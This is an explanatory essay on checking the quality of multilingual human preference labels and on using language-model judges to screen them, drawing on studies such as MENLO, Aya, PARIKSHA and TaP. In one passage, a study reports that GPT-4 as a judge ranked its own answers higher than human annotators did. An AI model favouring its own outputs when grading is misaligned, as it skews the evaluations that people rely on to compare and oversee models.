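Even good instructions can produce agreement that has little to do with the language. HelpSteer3 instructed annotators to slightly prefer the shorter of two answers they considered tied. Two annotators who follow this rule will agree on every pair they both consider tied, and someone who can't read Korean but always picks the shorter answer will agree with them. Annotators were also supposed to ignore small grammatical errors unless the answers otherwise looked equal, so high agreement doesn't show that they noticed such errors.

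Copying is easier to find if only a few people do it. A pod of eight annotators has 28 pairs. If most pairs agree on about 73% of their shared items, the lab should check a pair that agrees on 95 out of 100, since honest annotators would almost never do so by chance. Software can make copying harder by shuffling the order of the answers separately for each annotator. If one person then tells another to click "second answer", they will choose the same answer only about half the time, though they can get around this by sharing the first words of the answer instead. If the whole pod copies, no pair will stand out. Sending some of the same items to annotators from a different vendor gives the lab a comparison that the first pod can't easily manipulate.

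Secret chatbot use is harder to detect because it can increase agreement within a pod. *TaP* (2025) compares preference labels on 300 prompts and finds that people agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and language models more than 90%. A pod whose annotators each secretly used a different chatbot might therefore appear more consistent than an honest pod.

The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine model judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. A standard formula for this loss is:

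effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two independent raters, and five raters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies this problem, and *JABER* (2026) tries to estimate, for each existing label, whether it is correct and whether a shared bias is present.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

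In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the correct labels and each annotator's accuracy together. The calculation starts from the majority choice on each pair and measures how often each annotator matches it. It then gives the more accurate annotators more weight, re-estimates the correct labels, and repeats until the results stop changing. The full method estimates separate error rates for each correct label, which reveals annotators who are biased toward one choice.

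This sounds circular, but agreement does contain information about accuracy if people make mistakes independently. Suppose every pair has a better answer and the software shuffles the positions. If A and B find the better answer with probabilities a and b, then:

2 × (agreement between A and B) − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Suppose rater A agrees with B on 58% of pairs and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If a is A's accuracy, then (2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for B and C. When B and C both disagree with A, the odds are 4 to 1 that A is right.

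The equations hold equally well if A is right 10% of the time and B and C are each right 40% of the time. The method works only if most annotators do better than chance, so it can't detect a group in which everyone reads the scale backwards.

The method also fails when annotators share their mistakes. Suppose two of five annotators judge carefully and are right 84% of the time, while the other three give every pair to the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. The three always agree with one another, and each agrees with each careful annotator on about 64% of pairs. If the method treats all five as independent, it will estimate that the three are always right and that the careful annotators are right only 64% of the time. The final labels will then be the chatbot's, with 70% of them right. If the lab instead counted the three as one annotator and took a majority vote, about 89% of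 the labels would be right.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding more raters doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In one of their examples, with three raters, a method that assumes independence gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even when it uses each rater's correct accuracy. They also describe cases in which every rater does better than chance, but the error rate of such a method stays the same no matter how many raters are added.

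Their alternative adds a term for each pair of raters that captures how strongly the two tend to vote alike, whatever the right answer is. It did better than the older methods on three real datasets with language models as the raters. A pod of eight raters would need 28 such terms, so the lab would need many items that the same people had all labelled. The data alone also can't show whether two raters agree because they copy or because both are accurate.

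### Paying annotators to match one another

Some payment schemes try to make honest work more profitable when nobody knows the right answers. Economists call them peer prediction. The simplest one pays two annotators whenever their labels match, but they can earn the maximum by always clicking the same position. A better scheme also subtracts the matches they would get without looking at the same pair:

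payment = (match on a shared pair) − (match on two different pairs)

A match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0. The table shows average payments when the software shuffles the answers.

| Strategy of both annotators | Matches on shared pairs | Matches on different pairs | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 73% | 50% | 0.23 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always click the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
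| Copy each other's clicks | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Ask the same chatbot | about 100% | 50% | about 0.50 |
| Pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The copying row assumes that both annotators see the answers in the same order. The scheme makes careful judgment more profitable than random or repetitive clicking, but copying pays more than twice as well as careful judgment. Choosing the longer answer also pays more than twice as well, and annotators can do it without talking to each other. Increasing the pay for matching gives annotators more reason to coordinate.

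One solution is to pay annotators only for agreement beyond what copying a chatbot would produce. Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a version of this in their work on LLM-corrupted crowdsourcing, described earlier. The lab has a language model label the same pairs, then checks whether two annotators still agree more than expected after accounting for the model's choices. If both simply copy that model, they earn nothing for agreeing. A lab could account for answer length in the same way, so that annotators gain nothing by always picking the longer answer. But it has to guess which chatbot or shortcut annotators are using, and it needs enough shared pairs to measure the remaining agreement.

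## What does a trusted lead annotator add, and who checks the lead?

A trusted lead annotator does for Tamil roughly what Stiennon and colleagues did for English. She can notice a stilted sentence that translation would hide, or a mistake that a whole language pod agrees on. But the research team can't read her work either, and her mistakes spread further than anyone else's because the other annotators learn from her.

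### What the lead does

The lead's first job is to screen recruits. A phone call or a few written sentences will expose many people who don't know the language. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, researchers asked Chinese-speaking participants to copy a line by the Tang poet Li Bai by hand, because earlier work had found many Chinese-speaking bots. They removed one submission that looked AI-generated. This is a good test for bots but a weak test of whether a person knows Chinese, since a patient person can copy characters without understanding them.

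The lead also writes gold items, pairs of answers whose correct label she fixes in advance. For German, she might take a good answer, make a copy with "der Mädchen" in place of "das Mädchen", and record the original as better. Someone who relies on a translation will see two identical answers and have to guess. One answer in each pair needs to be obviously better, because otherwise the item tests whether a recruit shares the lead's taste.

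Suppose each recruit labels 20 gold items and needs 16 right to pass. A recruit who gets 95% of such items right will fail about once in 400 tries, and one who guesses will pass about once in 170. If the lead keeps mixing gold items into the regular work, she can also notice when someone else takes over a tested annotator's account.

The third task is feedback, which a lead should give only after an annotator has recorded her own choice. The non-English annotators in *Pushback in a Haystack* saw the lead's marks first because fully training all ten annotators would have taken too long. Pairs of annotators then reached kappas of 0.87 to 0.89 in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, compared with 0.82 in English, where annotators saw no marks beforehand. German was slightly lower, at 0.80. The languages differ in other ways, but seeing the same marks first probably raised agreement.

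The lead then settles disputes. If two annotators label every pair and agree on 73%, she decides the other 27%. Many of those will be matters of taste, so her taste will decide them unless she can record that neither answer is clearly better. Some disputes come from problems with the instructions. *Pushback in a Haystack* started with seven categories of phrase and cut them to four because people couldn't separate the others consistently in practice rounds.

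Finally, the lead reports to the research team, who can't check a statement like "The Tamil labels look good." She can instead list the labels she changed, with the phrase that made her change each one. The researchers can then count how often she overruled each annotator and send some of her corrections to another Tamil speaker, but the list won't show them the bad labels she didn't change.

### How Meta built MENLO

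*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Meta built with leads of this kind, whom the paper calls expert annotators. It covers 47 language varieties, including separate ones for Spanish in Spain and in Mexico and for Hindi in Latin letters. Native speakers translated English prompts and filled in local details such as holidays. Language models wrote two answers to each prompt, and at least three annotators rated both from 1 to 5, so a higher rating for one answer amounts to a preference. The dataset has 6,423 pairs and 81,014 annotations.

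The researchers recruited annotators through outside companies and required them to come from the region where the language variety is spoken. They used test items to screen more than 1,000 people before the real annotation began. They also trained one or two experts per language, who gave the other annotators feedback and wrote gold labels for some items. When the researchers later tested judge models, they treated an expert's label as the right answer wherever they had one, even if several annotators disagreed with it, and used the annotators' average elsewhere.

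The project started with a pilot that included five languages the researchers spoke. They still "struggled to reach consistent and reliable agreement" on localized tone, their term for whether answers suited local culture and manners. They rewrote the prompts, built new labelling software and made the guidelines more concrete, for example by specifying that a helpful answer had to try to do what the user asked and also sound caring. The table shows how often two ratings of the same answer for localized tone were within one point of each other.

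| Language | Pilot | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 75% | 84% |
| German | 74% | 92% |
| Hindi | 74% | 92% |
| Italian | 79% | 71% |
| Russian | 71% | 79% |
| All five | 75% | 84% |

These percentages overstate agreement because the measure counts any two ratings within one point of each other as agreeing. Two ratings on a five-point scale can combine in 25 ways, and 13 of those are within one point, so people choosing every rating equally often would reach 52% by chance. MENLO's annotators mostly gave high ratings, which raises the chance level further. A distribution of 5% ones, 10% twos, 18% threes, 27% fours and 40% fives has about the same average and spread as the real ratings for localized tone. Two ratings drawn at random from it would be within one point 64% of the time. If the Italian ratings were spread like this, 71% would be only slightly better than chance.

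The experts' contribution to the overall rise is hard to estimate because the prompts, guidelines and software also changed. Whitehouse and colleagues don't explain why Italian got worse. Agreement on factual accuracy in the local context was 78% in both the pilot and the full dataset, although the full dataset covers many more languages.

Krippendorff's alpha for the whole dataset is 0.84, and the averages for individual languages range from 0.79 (Czech, Russian and the Spanish of Spain) to 0.85 (Gujarati and Swahili). The lowest alpha for any one quality is 0.73, for fluency in Australian English, which the researchers could read. The narrow range is some evidence that no language is full of random ratings, but agreement would also be high if an expert taught her own taste to everyone in a pod.

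The alpha is also hard to reconcile with the other agreement figures. Across the dataset, 80% of ratings of the same answer were within one point, so 20% were at least two points apart. The average squared difference must then be at least 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.20, so two unrelated ones would have an average squared difference of about 2 × 1.20² = 2.88. With squared differences, alpha could be at most about

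1 − 0.8/2.88 = 0.72

The published 0.84 may use a different measure of distance, or the two figures may cover different sets of ratings.

Whitehouse and colleagues also don't say how many recruits failed the screening, what share of the items had gold labels, or who checked the experts. They mention only a minimum of three annotators per pair, but the dataset has about 12.6 annotations per pair, which would mean about six annotators if each annotation is a rating of one answer. For a later test of a trained assistant, they used human raters in only ten widely used languages, "where we can ensure annotation quality". This suggests that they were less sure of the quality in the other 37.

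### Aya's volunteers

A lab can also look for people who care about the language and don't work for a vendor. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project in which volunteers wrote and edited prompts and answers, rather than preference labels. The project produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages. Volunteers called Language Ambassadors represented individual languages. The Telugu ambassador told a newspaper that the team had included as many *Sathakams*, a traditional kind of poem, as it could find. A researcher who didn't know Telugu would probably not have noticed if they had been left out.

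Aya's volunteers also argued with the coordinators about which varieties were languages and which were dialects. A vendor's employee might be less willing to tell a client that its list of languages is wrong. But volunteers can leave at any time. The Armenian ambassador dropped out because of a conflict in the country, and a group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out.

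Aya relied on peer review to check quality. One person wrote a prompt and answer, another could rate and edit them, and a third could rate the edit. A public leaderboard showed each contributor's quality score, which was the average rating others gave their work. Contributors earned two points for a new example and up to three for reviewing one, with one point for the rating and one each for editing the prompt and the answer.

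People earned those points for making changes, whether or not the text needed them. The guidelines also encouraged them to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers became noticeably longer after the project introduced the quality score, and reviewers tended to approve longer examples (a correlation of 0.27). The longer answers may well have been better, but the ratings can't show whether they were, because the reviewers were following the same advice as the writers.

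Peer review also requires enough contributors to check each other's work. In Zulu and Sindhi, one person did all the writing and editing, and in 12 languages the five most active people supplied every example. English had 130 contributors, but it was a second language for 95 of them, so they might have missed some of the same mistakes. One person made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, and at least some of these used a passage as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, with no instruction. Singh and colleagues give this as an example of why the project needed systematic review.

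### Iceland's volunteers

OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes a smaller arrangement that produced preference labels. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, chief executive of the Icelandic language-technology company Miðeind, assembled 40 volunteers to help train GPT-4. For each prompt, the volunteers chose the best of four answers, then edited it into an ideal one. OpenAI doesn't describe a second person checking the choices or the edits.

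The page includes an answer about babies napping outdoors and a version "corrected for grammar and spelling". The correction fixes several mistakes, such as a missing accent in *rólegri* ("calmer"), but both versions contain *nægur klætt*, which the page translates as "enough dressed". *Nægur* is a masculine adjective, and the phrase seems to need an adverb such as *nægilega* ("sufficiently"). Here the awkward English translation makes the error noticeable. It may have been a slip in preparing the web page, but it shows how easily an error can survive when nobody else reviews a team's only corrected version.

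*The Icelandic Approach* (2024), written by Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs with the company Miðeind, says the volunteers' work was meant to show how much effort a small language would need. Iceland later gave OpenAI more than four billion words of Icelandic text and a set of tests of how well models handled the language. Miðeind also developed those tests, which the document says guided OpenAI's developers and confirmed that the models were gradually improving.

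One company, Miðeind, therefore both led the volunteers and measured the results. If it had a mistaken idea of good Icelandic, it could have scored the same mistake as correct in its tests. But Miðeind had good reasons to be honest. It was using GPT-4 in its own voice assistant, so bad Icelandic would have hurt its product. It also publishes a leaderboard of its test results, so other Icelandic speakers can question them.

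### When the lead is the problem

A careful, honest lead can still do a lot of damage. Suppose a lead from Cairo writes 20 gold items for Arabic, and the "right" answer to five of them is right only to an Egyptian. If the pass mark is 16, an Egyptian recruit who gets each item right 95% of the time will almost certainly pass. An equally careful Moroccan who prefers the opposite answer on those five will pass only about 11% of the time. The lead will end up with a pod whose members agree with her and with one another, and she can truthfully report that the test screened out annotators who disagreed.

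A lead who works for the vendor also has a conflict of interest. If she reports that a third of the labels are bad, her employer may have to replace them for free or lose the contract. She can avoid this without lying by attributing doubtful labels to differences in taste, an explanation that is often true and that nobody at the lab can dispute. Whitehouse and colleagues don't say whether their experts worked for the companies that supplied the other annotators.

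A dishonest annotator spoils only his own labels, but a dishonest lead can spoil the labels for a whole language because he could make nearly every check useless. If someone like the coordinator in AlgorithmWatch's investigation became a lead, he could hire his own team, give them the gold answers and reject everyone else for poor quality. The lab would see high test scores, high agreement and a favourable report.

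### Checking the lead

The best protection against one lead's dialect or taste is probably to hire two leads from different places who don't know each other. They should write gold items separately and then label each other's. A Moroccan lead would agree with the Egyptian lead on only about 14 or 15 of the Egyptian lead's 20 items, so the team would discover the disagreement before rejecting any recruits. The team wouldn't know whose Arabic to prefer, but it could remove the disputed items or set up a separate pod for each variety.

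Each lead's recruits can also label the other lead's gold items. If one lead has leaked the answers, her recruits will do very well on her items and much worse on the other lead's. This works only if the leads are strangers, which is hard to arrange in a small language community and can be hard even in a large one. Sindhi has tens of millions of speakers, but Aya had only one active Sindhi contributor.

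Hiring at least one lead from outside the vendor removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The lab should choose her and pay her by the hour, regardless of what she finds. A university teacher or professional editor could do the job part-time. She may still have an incentive to report too many problems, since finding them brings her more work, so the lab needs to test whether she rejects good labels as well as whether she accepts bad ones.

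The team can run that test with planted errors, even if nobody on it reads the language:

1. Choose 40 pairs on which at least three annotators strongly preferred the same answer.
2. Reverse the recorded label on 20 of them and leave the other 20 alone.
3. Mix all 40 into the labels that the lead reviews.
4. Count how many reversed labels she corrects and how many of the others she changes.

A lead who approves everything will correct none of the reversed labels. One who changes half the labels at random will change about ten in each group. A careful lead should correct most of the reversed labels and leave most of the others alone. If she doesn't, the team should ask her to explain her choices before blaming her, because the annotators may have copied one another or all made the same mistake.

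Planted errors are a better test of whether the lead reads the pairs and reports honestly than of how well she knows the language. A lead who secretly uses a chatbot could pass, because the pairs have clear winners. To test her on grammar or politeness, the lab would need another fluent speaker to plant subtler errors, such as "der Mädchen" instead of "das Mädchen".

The most direct check is to have new native speakers relabel a sample. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tears or Cheers?* for a dataset in seven languages. For each short scene, at least five native speakers had chosen which of 14 emotions a person would feel. The researchers then recruited two more speakers per language who had not worked on the dataset. Each labelled 100 text-only scenes and 70 with pictures, and the researchers compared these labels with the originals. Alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from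 0.79 in Arabic to 0.93 in Spanish for text-only scenes, and from 0.69 in Swahili to 0.77 in Chinese for those with pictures.

The check took 2,380 labels, compared with at least 54,000 for the dataset, so it added fairly little work. A lab shouldn't expect such high agreement on preference labels, because people are more likely to agree that a scene is sad than that one good answer is slightly better than another. Dai and colleagues don't say where they found the additional speakers. The original annotators came from Prolific, and if the new ones did too, both groups could include the same kinds of unsuitable people.

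For preference labels, the new speakers should choose an answer before they see the existing label or the lead's comments. The lab should recruit them without help from the lead or the vendor, because a lead who picks her own checkers can choose people who learned the language, or the job, from her.

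## Can a language model screen the labels?

A language model can compare every pair of Tamil answers in an afternoon and list the labels that differ from its own choices. Most of the listed labels will be correct, so a fluent speaker still has to check them. If the model picks the better answer 70% of the time, the speaker will find roughly twice as many errors per hour with the list as without it. Models also tend to be weakest on the questions that most need a native speaker, and they will usually fail to flag labels that an annotator copied from a similar model.

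### How the screen works

The lab gives a judge model the prompt and both answers, but not the annotator's label.

1. The judge compares the two answers, then compares them again with their positions swapped.
2. If it picks the same answer both times, the lab records that as its choice. If it changes its pick, the lab records no opinion.
3. Software flags every label that favors the opposite answer.
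4. A fluent speaker reviews the flagged pairs.

Swapping the order of the two answers matters because some models favor an answer based on its position. The Chinese preference dataset *TaP* used a variant of this step in which models scored both answers in each order for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, and the researchers averaged the scores.

In the Turkish example about honey, a competent judge would pick "don't give honey before the age of one" whichever answer it saw first. If an annotator had labeled the second answer "much better", the screen would flag that label, and a Turkish speaker would confirm the error in a minute.

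### One flag in five

Suppose 100 of 1,000 Tamil labels are wrong, and the judge disagrees with 70% of the wrong labels and 30% of the right ones. It flags 70 wrong labels and 270 right ones. That is 340 flags, or 34% of all labels, and about one flag in five is a real error.

If e is the share of labels that are wrong, h the share of wrong labels the judge disagrees with, and f the share of right labels it disagrees with, then:

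share of flags that are errors = (e × h) / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

The table shows the result for worse and better judges, again with 100 wrong labels in 1,000.

| Judge disagrees with | Flags | Errors among the flags | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of wrong labels, 45% of right ones | 460 | 55 (12%) | 45 |
| 70% of wrong labels, 30% of right ones | 340 | 70 (21%) | 30 |
| 80% of wrong labels, 20% of right ones | 260 | 80 (31%) | 20 |
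| 90% of wrong labels, 10% of right ones | 180 | 90 (50%) | 10 |

If each review takes five minutes, checking the 340 flags in the second row takes about 28 hours and finds 70 errors. Checking 340 random labels would take just as long and find about 34. Checking the flags from the best judge in the table takes only 15 hours and finds 90.

The share of flagged labels that are actually wrong depends as much on the quality of the labels as on the quality of the judge. Suppose a judge flags 70% of wrong labels and 30% of correct ones. If 30% of all labels are wrong, half of the labels it flags are wrong, but if 2% are wrong, only about one flagged label in 22 is. A lab with a good team of Tamil annotators will therefore pay its reviewer mostly to confirm correct labels.

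A careful annotator would contradict about 27% of a colleague's labels, and so would a language model with the same taste and skill. The lab can avoid reviewing many of these disagreements by checking only the "much better" labels that the model contradicts with the responses shown in both orders, but it will then miss errors on closer pairs.

The table also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the pairs that annotators get wrong and the pairs they get right. That is probably too optimistic, since a pair that is hard for a person may well be hard for a model. Suppose that half the pairs are easy, so annotators always get them right and the judge does 90% of the time. On the other half, annotators are wrong 20% of the time and the judge is right half the time. Overall, 10% of the labels are still wrong and the judge is still right 70% of the time. But it now catches only 50 of the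 100 errors and flags 250 good labels, so only one in six flagged labels is wrong.

### What to do with the flags

Reviewers make mistakes too, and a reviewer who knows that every pair she sees was flagged may look for something to change. If she wrongly changes 10% of the 270 good labels and overlooks 10% of the 70 bad ones, she adds 27 errors and leaves seven. With the 30 errors that the judge missed, 64 of the 1,000 labels are still wrong, compared with 100 at the start and 30 if she had made no mistakes.

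The lab can reduce this problem by hiding the old label and the judge's choice, and by mixing in unflagged pairs. The unflagged pairs also let the lab estimate how many errors the judge misses.

Deleting all the flagged labels is cheaper than reviewing them. It would lower the error rate from 10% to about 4.5%, since 30 of the remaining 660 labels would be wrong. But it would also remove 270 good labels, including those that were right because the annotator had knowledge of Tamil that the judge lacked. The reward model would then be trained mainly on labels that match the judge's, most of which the lab could have produced without hiring annotators.

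Flags are better evidence about annotators than about single labels. The next table uses a judge that picks the better answer 70% of the time, regardless of which answer the annotator chose.

| Annotator | Right labels | Labels the judge disagrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 84% | 36% |
| Reads half the pairs and guesses on the rest | 67% | 43% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully but reverses the scale | 16% | 64% |

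Across 200 labels, these rates vary by chance by about seven points either way. A judge this weak can therefore distinguish a random clicker from a careful reader, and can easily spot someone who reads the scale backwards. It will often fail to distinguish a careful reader from someone who reads only half the pairs. The lab should compare annotators who labelled similar pairs, because harder pairs produce more flags.

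### Checking the written reasons

A model can also check whether an annotator's written reason fits the label. If she writes "the second answer is clearer and gives an example" but records "first answer much better", she may have clicked the wrong button or misread the scale. A researcher who knows no Tamil could spot this mismatch if the reason is in English, but a model can check thousands of reasons at little cost.

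A model can check whether the annotator's reason is true of the answers only if it can read the language. If the annotator complains that the first necklace answer never mentions silver, the model can search the Tamil text and quote any sentence that mentions it. A researcher can then have a translator check that one sentence.

A reason can be true but too generic to be useful, such as "more helpful and complete," which would fit almost any pair. To find annotators who write only such reasons, the lab could show a model one reason alongside five pairs from the same annotator and ask which pair it was written for. If the model does no better across 50 reasons than the 20% expected from guessing, the reasons contain almost nothing specific to the answers. The annotator may still have judged the pairs carefully but disliked writing in English.

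A reason written by a chatbot will usually pass all these checks. It will match the choice and mention details from the answers, because the chatbot was given the answers. AI-text detectors can't reliably catch it either.

### MENLO's judge tests

The calculations above depend on how often a judge picks the better answer. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this with eight language models on MENLO, a dataset Meta built with trained experts that contains native speakers' ratings in 47 language varieties. The models graded the answers in 1,766 held-out pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers used these grades to determine whether each model favored the first answer, the second or neither, and compared that with the human ratings. Random guessing among the three outcomes would be right a third of the time.

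| How the model judged | Matched the human outcome |
|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 37–45% |
| One at a time, with three graded examples | 37–46% |
| Both answers together | 50–59% |
| Both together, after reinforcement learning on MENLO (two models) | 60–63% |

The best untrained judge was GPT-4.1, with 59.2%. Showing a model both answers helped far more than showing it examples of graded answers. One likely reason is that a model grading answers separately often gives both a 4, which counts as a tie. *TaP* found the same thing in early trials and switched to comparisons.

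Detailed grading instructions made less difference. Giving the models the full instructions, rather than just the names of the five grades, raised their agreement with the human outcome by about 2.5 points when they graded answers separately and by about one point when they saw both. A lab should therefore work on comparing pairs before refining the instructions.

A judge that scores 59% wouldn't necessarily flag 41% of the labels. Many of the judge's mismatches involve a tie on one side, and the screen described above doesn't flag a label just because the judge had no preference.

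Whitehouse and colleagues also trained two models on the human ratings. The better one, a version of Llama 4 Scout, reached 62.6%, and they describe its agreement as comparable to that of human annotators. Training a smaller model only on the English ratings made it worse across the 47 varieties. A lab that wants to train a Tamil judge therefore needs the trustworthy Tamil labels that it lacks.

The smaller model, trained on all the languages, matched the human outcome on 82% of the Turkish pairs and 38% of the Bengali ones. The test had only about 38 pairs per language, so much of that gap could be chance. If the model's true match rate were 60% in every language, the 47 results would typically range from about 42% to 78% by chance alone. The Bengali result is a reason for suspicion, but a lab would need many more Bengali pairs to confirm it.

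The small model had the most trouble with local facts. Before training, its macro-F1 score, which weights the five grades equally, was 43 out of 100 for grading tone but only 22.5 for grading the accuracy of answers about local matters. Training barely improved the second score. The model may therefore flag correct labels from a Tamil annotator who knows what people cook for a local festival. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving such models a search tool.

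### Ten Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these comparisons between human and model judgments, also found problems with Bengali. It collected about 90,000 human judgments of answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages. The data company Karya supplied the annotators, native speakers who worked on smartphones. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language, half about health and finance and half about local culture, such as why a girl's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child in Telugu families.

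Three annotators compared each pair of answers and recorded a spoken reason for their choice. A spoken reason is harder to fake with a chatbot than a typed one, because the annotator at least has to read the chatbot's words aloud in the right language. A lab could have a model transcribe the recordings and then apply the checks used for written reasons, though transcription is probably less accurate in smaller languages.

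GPT-4 then judged the same pairs with similar instructions. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped, and both the annotators and GPT-4 chose the same answer more than 90% of the time on average.

In a second task, annotators and GPT-4 scored single answers for made-up content, quality and acceptable language. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for both tasks.

| Task and questions | Annotators with one another | Annotators' combined verdict with GPT-4 |
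|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers, all questions | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Comparing two answers, cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Comparing two answers, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Scoring one answer, all questions | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Scoring one answer, cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Scoring one answer, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The gap between 0.54 and 0.49 is small partly because the comparison favors GPT-4. A combined verdict from three people contains fewer mistakes than one person's, so a judge as good as a typical annotator should agree with it more often than two annotators agree with each other.

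GPT-4's agreement with the annotators also varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. When it compared pairs of answers, it agreed with them very little in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, but in Hindi and Kannada it agreed with them at least as much as they agreed with one another. When it scored single answers, agreement was especially low in Bengali and Odia. The annotators agreed with one another about equally in all ten languages on that task, so careless annotation is unlikely to explain the low agreement. MENLO's Bengali result came from a different model and different answers, so the two Bengali results are less likely to both be due to chance.

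GPT-4's mistakes followed patterns that matter if it is used to screen labels. When the annotators found made-up content in both answers, they picked a winner 53% of the time, while GPT-4 picked one 87% of the time. From reading examples, the researchers concluded that confidently stated falsehoods could mislead GPT-4, and that it was worse than people at noticing grammatical mistakes in the Indian languages. GPT-4 also ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher than the annotators did.

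Like the annotators, GPT-4 slightly favored longer answers. A screen built on it would therefore be less likely to flag an annotator who always picks the longer one.

A judge that is weak in grammar can both flag correct labels and approve wrong ones. In the Japanese example about scratching one's back, a judge that chose by the scores Nakai and colleagues measured would flag the careful annotator's label and approve the label of someone who picked the wordy sentence.

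GPT-4 did better at ranking the 30 models. The ranking from its comparisons matched the annotators' fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.76, where 1 means the same order. A ranking combines thousands of comparisons, so random mistakes tend to cancel out. A model that reliably identifies the better assistant in Tamil can therefore still be poor at judging whether a single Tamil label is wrong.

### Does a judge treat languages alike?

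A lab might test its judge in English and hope the results carry over to Tamil. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, examined this by giving five models the same content in up to 20 languages at a time and 25 overall. The tasks included reading questions, maths problems, summaries, dialogue and translation. Each model marked answers as correct or incorrect, and in a separate test graded them from 1 to 5.

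Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa among them. They report an average of about 0.3, but the yes-or-no results in their paper average 0.24 and the grades 0.17. Consistency was particularly poor in languages with little training data. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, which was trained for multilingual use.

Kappa here measures whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language, so a kappa of 0.3 doesn't mean that the models were usually wrong. Kappa can also be low when the verdicts mostly agree, if nearly all of them are approvals. Every answer in the study was a correct reference answer, so a good judge should have approved nearly everything. On the reading questions, GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers, but its kappa was only 0.14. Under the usual kappa formula, this implies that any two languages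 received the same verdict on about 96% of the items.

The study also shows only how often a judge rejects a good answer, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100% despite being useless as a screen. On the maths problems, even the best model, GPT-4o, rejected 15% of the correct solutions.

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) fixed this by making about half the answers wrong. GPT-4.1 was right 83% of the time on questions about cause and effect and 95% on story endings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 85% and 92% of the time. Yet the kappas across languages were only 0.18 to 0.44.

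Those figures are hard to reconcile. If half the answers are wrong and a judge is right about 95% of the time in each language, its verdicts in any two languages must match on at least 89% of items, which means a kappa of nearly 0.8. The published kappa for that case is 0.29. The kappas may instead measure whether the judge makes its mistakes on the same items in each language. If so, the low values mean that its mistakes in Thai and Turkish, for example, overlap only partly.

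In the method Fu and Lu propose, the model translates an item into other languages and judges each version separately. If the verdicts differ too much, the model sees all of them with the reasons for each and judges again, for up to three rounds. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by two to three points. A lab could reasonably use the method for pairs that differ in content. It can't help much with grammar or politeness, because the translations may erase the difference that the annotator was judging.

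Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested whether better instructions could help. They collected more than a million scores from four open-weight models, using nine styles of instruction in 27 languages. The choice of model explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the style of instruction explained 1.2%. The best style also depended on the model. Writing the instructions in the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale, but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 overall and by more than two points in Yoruba.

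Most of those scores were for reference texts written by people, so they show how the judges behave but don't measure their accuracy. Mehrabi and colleagues checked the models against human opinion outside English using 12,565 machine translations involving African languages. The correlations between the models' scores and people's ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, which is weak for a tool meant to be used to overrule a native speaker. Averaged over that dataset and two English ones, the best of the methods tested was telling the model to act as an expert evaluator for the task and language, and the worst was translating the text into English before judging it.

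### A more encouraging result, with one annotator per language

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare the helpfulness of answers from models with and without their safety training. To check GPT-5-mini's judgments, they gave about 100 of the same answer pairs to one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese.

| Language | Cohen's kappa between the judge and one native speaker |
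|---|---|
| English | 0.66 |
| Korean | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.65 |

When neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. A judge that disagreed with about 10% of good labels would be close to the best judge in the first table.

A lab should probably expect a worse result in Tamil, for several reasons. Korean and Chinese have far more training text than most languages. Some of the pairs set a refusal against a helpful answer, which is an easy choice. With only 100 pairs, each kappa could be off by 0.1 or more, and one speaker's preferences may happen to match the judge's labels. The study is still good evidence that a judge doesn't have to do worse outside English.

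All the judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved quickly since. The old scores are a better guide to where a current judge is likely to fail than to how often it will fail. The lab needs to test its own judge in the language where it will use it.

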